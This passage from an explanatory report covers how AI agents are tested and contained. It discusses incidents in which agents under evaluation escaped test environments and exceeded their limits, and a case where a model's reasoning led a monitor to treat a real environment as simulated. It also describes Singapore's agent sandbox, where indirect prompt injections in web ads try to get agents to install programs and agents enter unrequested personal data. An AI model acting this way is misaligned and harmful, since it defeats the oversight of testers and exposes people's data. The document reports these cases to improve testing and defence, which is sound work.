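The new rules deal most directly with errors in the set-up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) lists practices the company asked its outside testers to adopt. By default, an agent has no internet access, and the only outside connection is to the model itself. The keys for that connection stay outside the test environment. Before every evaluation, testers verify the configuration and confirm that the task is solvable. They also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision and without internet access. AISI is also adding checks that tasks are solvable.

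Checking for an open connection would probably have prevented the breaches at Irregular. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had already blocked direct access. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk tests and puts two separate layers of network controls around them. It also removed the package service from the affected research environment. These changes address the cause better than a connection check would, since one unknown flaw should no longer be enough to let an agent out. The company's report describes the controls but does not measure how well they withstand attack.

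To limit the risk from deliberately realistic tests, AISI requires testers to justify internet access and is building finer network controls for its simulated networks. Anthropic allows access case by case, after considering with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. Both policies should reduce the number of tests exposed to the internet. Tests that still need access will depend on monitoring, and testers will continue to switch off filters when they want to measure a model's full ability.

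Monitoring was often weak. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests. With six harmful runs among 141,006, a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one. A letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress criticised Anthropic for leaving an April incident undetected for about three months. The January incident went undetected for about seven months. Anthropic and AISI now call for monitors that follow each run live and can block actions. OpenAI is extending its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to its tests, and says this system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

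These claims rest on incidents that the companies had already studied, so they show less about new kinds of misconduct. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught the known behaviour. But one of its monitors for reviewing transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A rule that blocks unexpected connections avoids this weakness because it does not depend on the model's reasoning.

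OpenAI now also expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 27 June, staff had traced the alert to the test and still let the test run. The new rule would have made stopping the test the default. OpenAI is still developing the tools to halt tests across the whole company.

The agents' own conduct is the hardest cause to correct. Anthropic wants prompts to state which targets and actions are allowed, and to give instructions such as "You should not access the internet" rather than make claims about the environment that may be wrong. This is easy to do and would remove one excuse for exceeding the limits. In OpenAI's early experiments, adding its ordinary product instructions and software reduced attacks on outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But a tester who adds them is measuring a safer product rather than the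 underlying model. Both companies are also removing training tasks that reward cheating. The 30% rate in Anthropic's simulation suggests that testers should still assume an agent may try to exceed its limits.

The manufacturer can contain its own test more easily because its agents do not need the internet to process copied invoices. If an outside company hosts the model, software outside the test environment can hold the access key and allow only the connection to the model. Before each batch of trials, an employee can try to open an outside website and send an email from inside the environment, and start the batch only if both attempts fail. If the manufacturer hires a contractor, it should ask for a record of this check for every batch.

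## Government-run sandboxes for AI agents

The manufacturer can test its purchasing network alone, using copied invoices in a closed environment. Other trials require government involvement. A company that wants to test how an agent handles a government website needs help from the agency that runs the site, and only a government can suspend a licensing rule. Government sandboxes for AI have different purposes, and a company can easily misunderstand what it will gain from completing one.

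### Four purposes of a public trial

Some programmes are meant to show how agents behave, so failures are useful results and no product has to pass. In a speech reported by Fintech News Singapore, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo said that the errors and risks of agents that decide on people's behalf are "honestly not completely well understood".

A programme can instead test a particular product. This requires a fixed version, a pass mark set in advance and enough trials to support a conclusion. Engineers who change the agent every week in response to the trials may learn a lot, but they will have no result for the version they release.

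Other programmes relax rules or clarify how they apply, as Utah did when it let Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions. In Singapore, delivery and security robots will share public areas of the Punggol Digital District under an exemption from the Active Mobility Act, which regulates small vehicles on paths, according to the Economic Development Board's release *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* (2026). An exemption makes a trial legal but does not show that the robots are safe.

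Finally, a programme can give buyers assurance. Singapore's IMDA announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms on 14 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Accreditation can help a buyer judge whether a testing firm is competent, but the buyer still has to ask what the firm tested, because even a competent one may have examined only one agent in a network of five.

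### The trial by Google and three Singapore agencies

Google ran the AI Agents Sandbox with the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, IMDA and GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital services. The sandbox began in August 2025, lasted about four months and was mainly a learning programme. *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Google Cloud's AI Asia Event* announced that public agencies would get early access to the Computer Use API of Project Mariner, Google's browser agent. The partners published their findings on 20 May 2026.

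The trial tested only computer-use agents, which work from screenshots. Participants discussed collaboration between several agents only as a future possibility. They chose three uses with different levels of risk.

**Checking government websites.** The agents measured how fast pages loaded, tried the search functions and looked for faulty pages. The testers had planted faults, including inactive pages, filler text and web addresses from a test version of the site, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore reports that the agents correctly identified them. Planting faults is a good method because the testers know the right answers, but the agency's summary doesn't give the number of planted faults or false alarms. If there were ten faults, finding all ten would still be consistent with a miss rate of about 26%. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones, such as an out-of-date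 benefit rate on a page that otherwise looks normal.

Before a government chatbot goes live, testers send it many prompts to see whether it responds safely. In the trial, agents did this across different languages, formats and user interfaces. According to Fintech News Singapore's account of the full report, the agents achieved "close to full accuracy when entering prompts". The Cyber Security Agency's summary says the implementation had some errors, but neither account gives a percentage.

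After a prompt is entered correctly, a person or program also has to judge the answer. Even rare entry errors can matter. If an agent enters 10,000 prompts and gets 1% wrong, 100 planned tests never take place. If the chatbot would have failed 1% of all the tests, the number of missing tests equals the number of failures. Recording each missing test as a pass would make the chatbot look slightly safer than it is.

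Google's default filters on the model also interrupted the work by blocking some of the test prompts as harmful. The partners concluded that agents should be secure by default but allow limited adjustments for purposes such as testing. In a chatbot test, for example, the agent could be allowed to send harmful prompts to the chatbot's text box but nowhere else.

Agents guided applicants or social workers through a long application for social assistance. They asked about missing or inconsistent information, such as incomplete financial details. The testers also gave the agents personal information that the form did not require. The agents entered some of it anyway in what Fintech News Singapore calls "a significant number of cases", and only occasionally asked a person first.

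This use carried the highest stakes for individuals, because an error could delay money that a family needs or expose its finances. The published results cover completing the form, but don't establish whether applicants received the assistance they were entitled to or made fewer mistakes than they would have without the agent. Google advises developers to avoid using its computer-use feature for tasks that involve critical decisions, sensitive data or serious errors that cannot be corrected. A supervised trial is reasonable, but the results don't justify letting an agent submit applications alone.

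### Hidden instructions and human oversight

The testers examined indirect prompt injection in the website and social assistance uses by putting agents in situations where a web page could plausibly contain malicious instructions, such as in an advertisement. The instructions could mislead an agent into treating the malicious action as a necessary step in its task. For example, an advertisement might tell an agent that it must install a program before it can submit a form. The Cyber Security Agency lists running an attacker's code among the possible consequences.

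The social assistance agent also occasionally left the government site for other, potentially malicious websites because it treated ordinary text as an instruction. A filter that looks for attacks might not catch this, because the text may not contain one. A list of permitted websites, enforced outside the model, would keep the agent from leaving whether or not the text contained an attack.

The partners recommend that people approve higher-risk actions in advance. People can review lower-risk actions afterwards if the effects are reversible and anyone harmed has a way to seek redress. A private company can easily overlook the need for redress. If the purchasing network wrongly rejects a supplier, the manufacturer may be able to reverse the rejection in seconds, but nobody may notice the mistake unless the supplier has someone to contact.

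The trial also identified moments when an agent should turn to a person, such as when it lacks the information to complete a field. Doing so depends on the agent recognising what it doesn't know, because software can detect an empty field but not one the agent has filled with a plausible guess.

### Screenshots and identity

Screenshots let an agent use websites that weren't designed for agents. But a screenshot captures everything on the screen, which may include identity numbers and financial details that the task does not require. The partners found it technically difficult to determine what an agent needs to see. They suggest supplementing screenshots with other techniques when a page is dense and accuracy matters.

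In the purchasing network, a records agent that reads the supplier register from screenshots might see 40 suppliers' bank account numbers when it needs only one. It might also read the number from the wrong row. A database query for a single supplier avoids both problems, so the manufacturer should use screenshots only where the agent can't query the database directly.

The partners also found that agents fit poorly into a digital environment built mostly for people, and they suggest that systems for identity, authentication and permissions may have to change. If a citizen logs in and an agent takes over the browser, the website attributes the agent's actions to the citizen. It therefore cannot enforce a rule such as "an agent may fill in this form but not submit it". This is the borrowed login problem again, but here the website's owner has to help solve it, because the citizen cannot grant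 a narrower permission if the site offers only full access.

### What the trial leaves unknown about networks

The participants thought several agents might review, critique and improve each other's work. They called such approaches exploratory and expected problems with compatibility and governance. The trial therefore did not measure whether a second agent would catch a mistake or repeat it.

For example, one agent might collect an applicant's details and another might complete the form. The surplus information that agents entered in the trial would then pass through two agents, and perhaps two companies. The second agent might remove the surplus, or treat it as relevant because the first agent had sent it, and testing either agent alone would not show which would happen.

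The same applies if an agent misreads text, opens the wrong website and reports what it finds there to a coordinator. The trial also does not show whether authority narrows as agents delegate tasks, how long false information stays in shared memory, or how quickly operators can stop every agent. But its results support concern about networked agents that read web pages, because a single agent's weaknesses remain when another agent depends on it.

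### What passed into later guidance

The trial's influence is difficult to trace because the same agencies were writing guidance while it ran. The Cyber Security Agency published its draft addendum in October 2025, in the middle of the trial, and the final version four weeks after the findings. The agency may have used what it was learning from the trial. But the draft came out before the findings, and the final version kept the draft's main features, so the agreement between the addendum and the findings on matters such as prompt injection does not establish that one led to the other.

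The trial is more clearly connected to Singapore's governance framework for agents. IMDA released an updated version of the framework, with more than ten new case studies, on the same day as the trial's findings. GovTech and Google, two of the four partners, were among the contributors, according to EDB. *Singapore’s agentic AI framework gives government a practical path forward* (2026), a commentary for Australian public agencies, discusses the trial alongside the framework and mentions practical lessons about test data, records of agents' reasoning, and the wide range of actions open to a computer-use agent.

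IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* also has a section on systemic and multi-agent risks. That section cannot be based on results from this trial, which did not test any networks of agents.

The trial's links to later measures are even less certain. In June 2026, The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026) reported a plan for a registry that would help with the identity problem, at least for agents inside government. In October, IMDA launched a starter kit for testing agents. It covers the tools an agent uses, the information it accesses, its decisions, any unauthorised actions, and whether permissions and safeguards work. The Straits Times reports that IMDA consulted government agencies and more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Google. Both measures are consistent with the trial's findings, but neither news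 report names the trial as the reason.

On 7 October 2026, CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* reported that the Singapore government was continuing to run trials and was strengthening its frameworks for more autonomous systems.

### How other programmes compare

IMDA's Global AI Assurance Sandbox is closer to product testing. It grew out of a pilot that IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, started in early 2025, in which organisations tested their own AI systems. Changi General Hospital, for example, tested one that works with medical reports. Techgoondu (2025) reported that the new sandbox would also cover agents, data leaks and prompt injection. The sandbox would suit a manufacturer with a finished purchasing network better than the trial with Google, which studied uses the partners had chosen. But the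 hospital's test does not show how well the sandbox can assess a network of agents.

The July 2026 amendments to the European Union's AI Act gave national authorities an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to have at least one regulatory sandbox for AI in operation. In a sandbox, the authority and the company agree on a plan for a trial. The authority supervises the trial and can suspend it if a significant risk has no effective remedy. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines under the Act for breaches during the trial, but it remains liable for harm to other people. At the end, the company receives a report that it can use as evidence that its product complies with the Act.

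The new dates leave little time to use these sandboxes. Duties for most high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, four months after the deadline for opening a sandbox. If an authority opens its sandbox on the last day, a trial as long as Singapore's would end just as the duties begin. Duties for AI in products such as machinery start in August 2028, so its developers would have a year. The purchasing network is probably not high-risk, and its owner would gain little from protection against fines.

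The UK's AISI has tested agents directly, including in the 122 runs of July 2026. It has no power to approve or ban the models developers supply. Its tests provide more evidence than Singapore's trial about attacks, but less about ordinary public services.

| Programme | Participants | Powers | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agents Sandbox | Google and three Singapore agencies | No relief from rules announced | Findings on three uses of computer-use agents |
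| Global AI Assurance Sandbox | IMDA, the AI Verify Foundation and organisations that deploy AI | No relief from rules announced | Examples from the earlier pilot, such as the hospital's test |
| EU regulatory sandboxes | National authorities and AI companies | Supervise and suspend trials; conditional protection from fines | Authorities must publish annual reports or summaries of them |
| AISI's tests | AISI, with models from developers | None to approve or ban a model | Test results and a report on the July incident |
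| Utah's regulatory sandbox | The state's AI office and companies such as Doctronic | Temporary relief from specific state rules | Early safety reports on a service for real patients |

### The case for public involvement

Public bodies can provide access to services that companies cannot realistically copy. GovTech could plant faults on government websites and compare the agent's report with a list of them. An outside company could test its agent on the public pages but would not know which faults the agent had missed. Private companies control access to their own services in the same way, so this argument for government-run sandboxes is strongest for trials involving public services and weakest for the purchasing network.

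Public trials can also spread knowledge of failures. Google's partners published their finding that agents entered more personal data than necessary, and other developers can now test for this. A company that found the same fault in private might fix it and tell nobody. AISI reported its own mistakes as well as the agents' conduct. Publication helps others much more if it includes the test material and the number of trials, because a developer who reads only that something happened in a significant number of cases cannot tell whether a new version is better.

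Companies can also reduce the testing each has to do by combining results. If 20 companies each run 200 independent attack trials on the same system and see no successes, each can rule out success rates above about 1.5%. With their combined 4,000 trials, they can rule out rates above about 0.075%. The companies would have to use the same models, instructions and permissions, which is unlikely unless somebody organises the trials in advance.

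A government can organise joint testing among competitors. More than 50 organisations contributed to the update of Singapore's framework, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all advised on the starter kit. But agreeing on guidance is easier for companies than letting a rival's agent connect to their systems. A public body could hold both companies' logs and release only the results they had agreed to share. This would most benefit networks that span companies, because no participant can see the whole exchange.

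### Objections to these trials

The most obvious objection to Singapore's trial is that Google helped judge its own product. It supplied the agent, helped run the trial and co-wrote the report. On the day the report was published, Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced a national AI partnership with Google in *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (2026). A senior official said the partnership "allows us to deploy it at scale". The report's summary also gives Google's Agent2Agent protocol as an example of the open standards that agents will need.

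Involving a vendor helps because its engineers can explain why a filter blocked a test prompt and change the setting. Three public agencies also had a chance to object to the conclusions. The partners published findings that were inconvenient for Google, and these are fairly credible because a seller has little reason to invent faults in its own product. The conclusion that agents showed strong potential is harder to accept without numbers that an outsider could check.

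A separate tester would reduce the conflict of interest without excluding the vendor. Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI) took part in an international exercise in which the parties used different technical set-ups to test agents for data leaks in roles such as customer service and office work. The institute says the arrangement let each side challenge the other's approach. In a trial like Google's, the vendor could run the agent while another organisation chose the test cases and counted the failures.

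Participants in Singapore's trial prioritised three uses, and an agent that does well in those may do badly in many others. This is acceptable for a learning programme, because researchers can learn a lot from a few contrasting cases. However, success in the chosen cases would be a misleading estimate of how often agents succeed across government. To estimate that, the agencies would have to draw tasks at random from a list of real ones, including tasks that the agent seems unlikely to complete.

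The results also become outdated quickly. The findings were published nine months after the trial began. Teo had announced that the trial would use technology from Project Mariner, Google's browser agent, but Google shut the agent down in early May 2026, about two weeks before publication, according to Digital Trends.

But some findings still apply after the product ends. Google still offers computer use to developers as a preview feature, and any agent that works from screenshots may capture personal data, whichever model it runs on. Accuracy results for a particular model go out of date much sooner, so the agencies could keep the tests for use on new models instead of relying on old results. If GovTech saved its websites with planted faults, it could test a new model on them in far less than four months. It would need to replace some of the faults each time so that developers could not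 train for them.

### A trial of the purchasing network

The manufacturer needs no special permission to pay its bills, so its trial would be a product test. It might use the trial to decide whether the network may pay known suppliers up to £500 without an employee's approval. It should set the pass marks before the trial starts, when nobody has a favourable result to defend.

The trial could have three stages. In the first, testers attack the five agents as they process copied invoices in an isolated environment. In the second, the agents receive real invoices but cannot pay them, while employees process the same invoices as usual. If the network passes both stages, it would make small payments in the third, and the payment software would enforce limits.

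The manufacturer should compare the network with both its employees and simpler alternatives. Suppose employees need ten minutes for each of the 30 daily invoices, 24 of which match their contracts exactly. Conventional software could pay these 24, using a model only to read the invoices, and leave the other six to employees.

| Method | Employees' time per day |
|---|---|
| Employees process all 30 invoices | 300 minutes |
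| Software pays 24; employees process six | 60 minutes |
| Network drafts 24 payments for a two-minute approval each; employees process six | 108 minutes |
| Network drafts all 30 payments for a two-minute approval each | 60 minutes |

In the third row, the network saves employees over three hours a day but still does worse than the simpler software. Even if it handles all six difficult invoices correctly, it only matches that software. It becomes worthwhile only if employees can safely approve fewer payments, so the trial has to measure safety before it can establish any benefit. The manufacturer should also test a single agent with all the same tools, to find out whether dividing the work among five agents reduces harm.

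The main measurements would be:

| What to measure | How to measure it | Result that should stop the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on honest invoices | Compare the network's decisions with employees' decisions | Clearly more errors than employees make |
| How far false claims travel | Plant them in supplier emails and follow them through every message | A payment that breaks the limits |
| Damage from a compromised agent | Let testers control each agent in turn | Access or payments beyond that agent's role |
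| Lasting effects | Send genuine invoices after each attack | The network rejects an honest supplier because of a false note |
| Employees' attention | Plant bad payments among their approval requests | They catch less than the agreed share |
| Ability to stop | Order an unannounced shutdown | Any agent or delegated task continues past the time limit |

For honest invoices, the second stage would need to last longer than the manufacturer might expect. Suppose that after 1,000 invoices, or about seven weeks, the network got 20 wrong that employees got right, and employees got ten wrong that the network got right. If the two were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 10% of the time. If those counts doubled to 40 and 20 after 2,000 invoices, the chance would be about 1%. Someone who doesn't know which decision came from the network should settle the disagreements,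 because employees make mistakes too.

The testers could track false claims by recording each handoff in the trials where the rule on registered bank accounts is switched off. Suppose they send 400 fraudulent invoices. The intake agent presents the false note as fact in 200, the coordinator accepts 80 of these, and the checking agent approves 40. The overall failure rate is 10%, but the counts at each handoff are more useful for choosing a remedy. If a fixed message format reduced the 200 to 20 and the other agents performed as before, the checking agent would approve four payments. The testers should confirm this with a new run, because the claims that still get through may be more persuasive than average, and the later agents would then catch a smaller share of them.

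If the rule blocks all 40 payments once it is turned back on, the manufacturer's protection depends on one piece of software. The testers would then need to try just as hard to change a bank account in the register.

The test of employees' attention must not put money at risk. The payment software should recognise planted requests and block them even if an employee approves them, without revealing to employees which requests are planted. If employees catch 40 of 50 planted requests, their true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. A manufacturer that had assumed they would catch 95% would have to strengthen its other safeguards.

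The manufacturer would also have to keep the models, instructions and permissions fixed during each stage. If the vendor replaces its model every three months, a four-month stage will end with a different version from the one it started with. The purchase contract should therefore require the vendor to keep the tested version available until the trial ends.

A public body would add most by testing how the network interacts with outside organisations. It could bring in a bank to test whether a payment can be recalled, and a haulage company whose agent confirms deliveries. Testers could have the haulage agent send a false confirmation and see whether the manufacturer's coordinator requests the signed delivery record. They could also cancel the coordinator's authority halfway through a request and measure how long the other company continues to accept it. Such a trial would produce evidence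 about how agents from different organisations work together, which Singapore's participants discussed but did not test.
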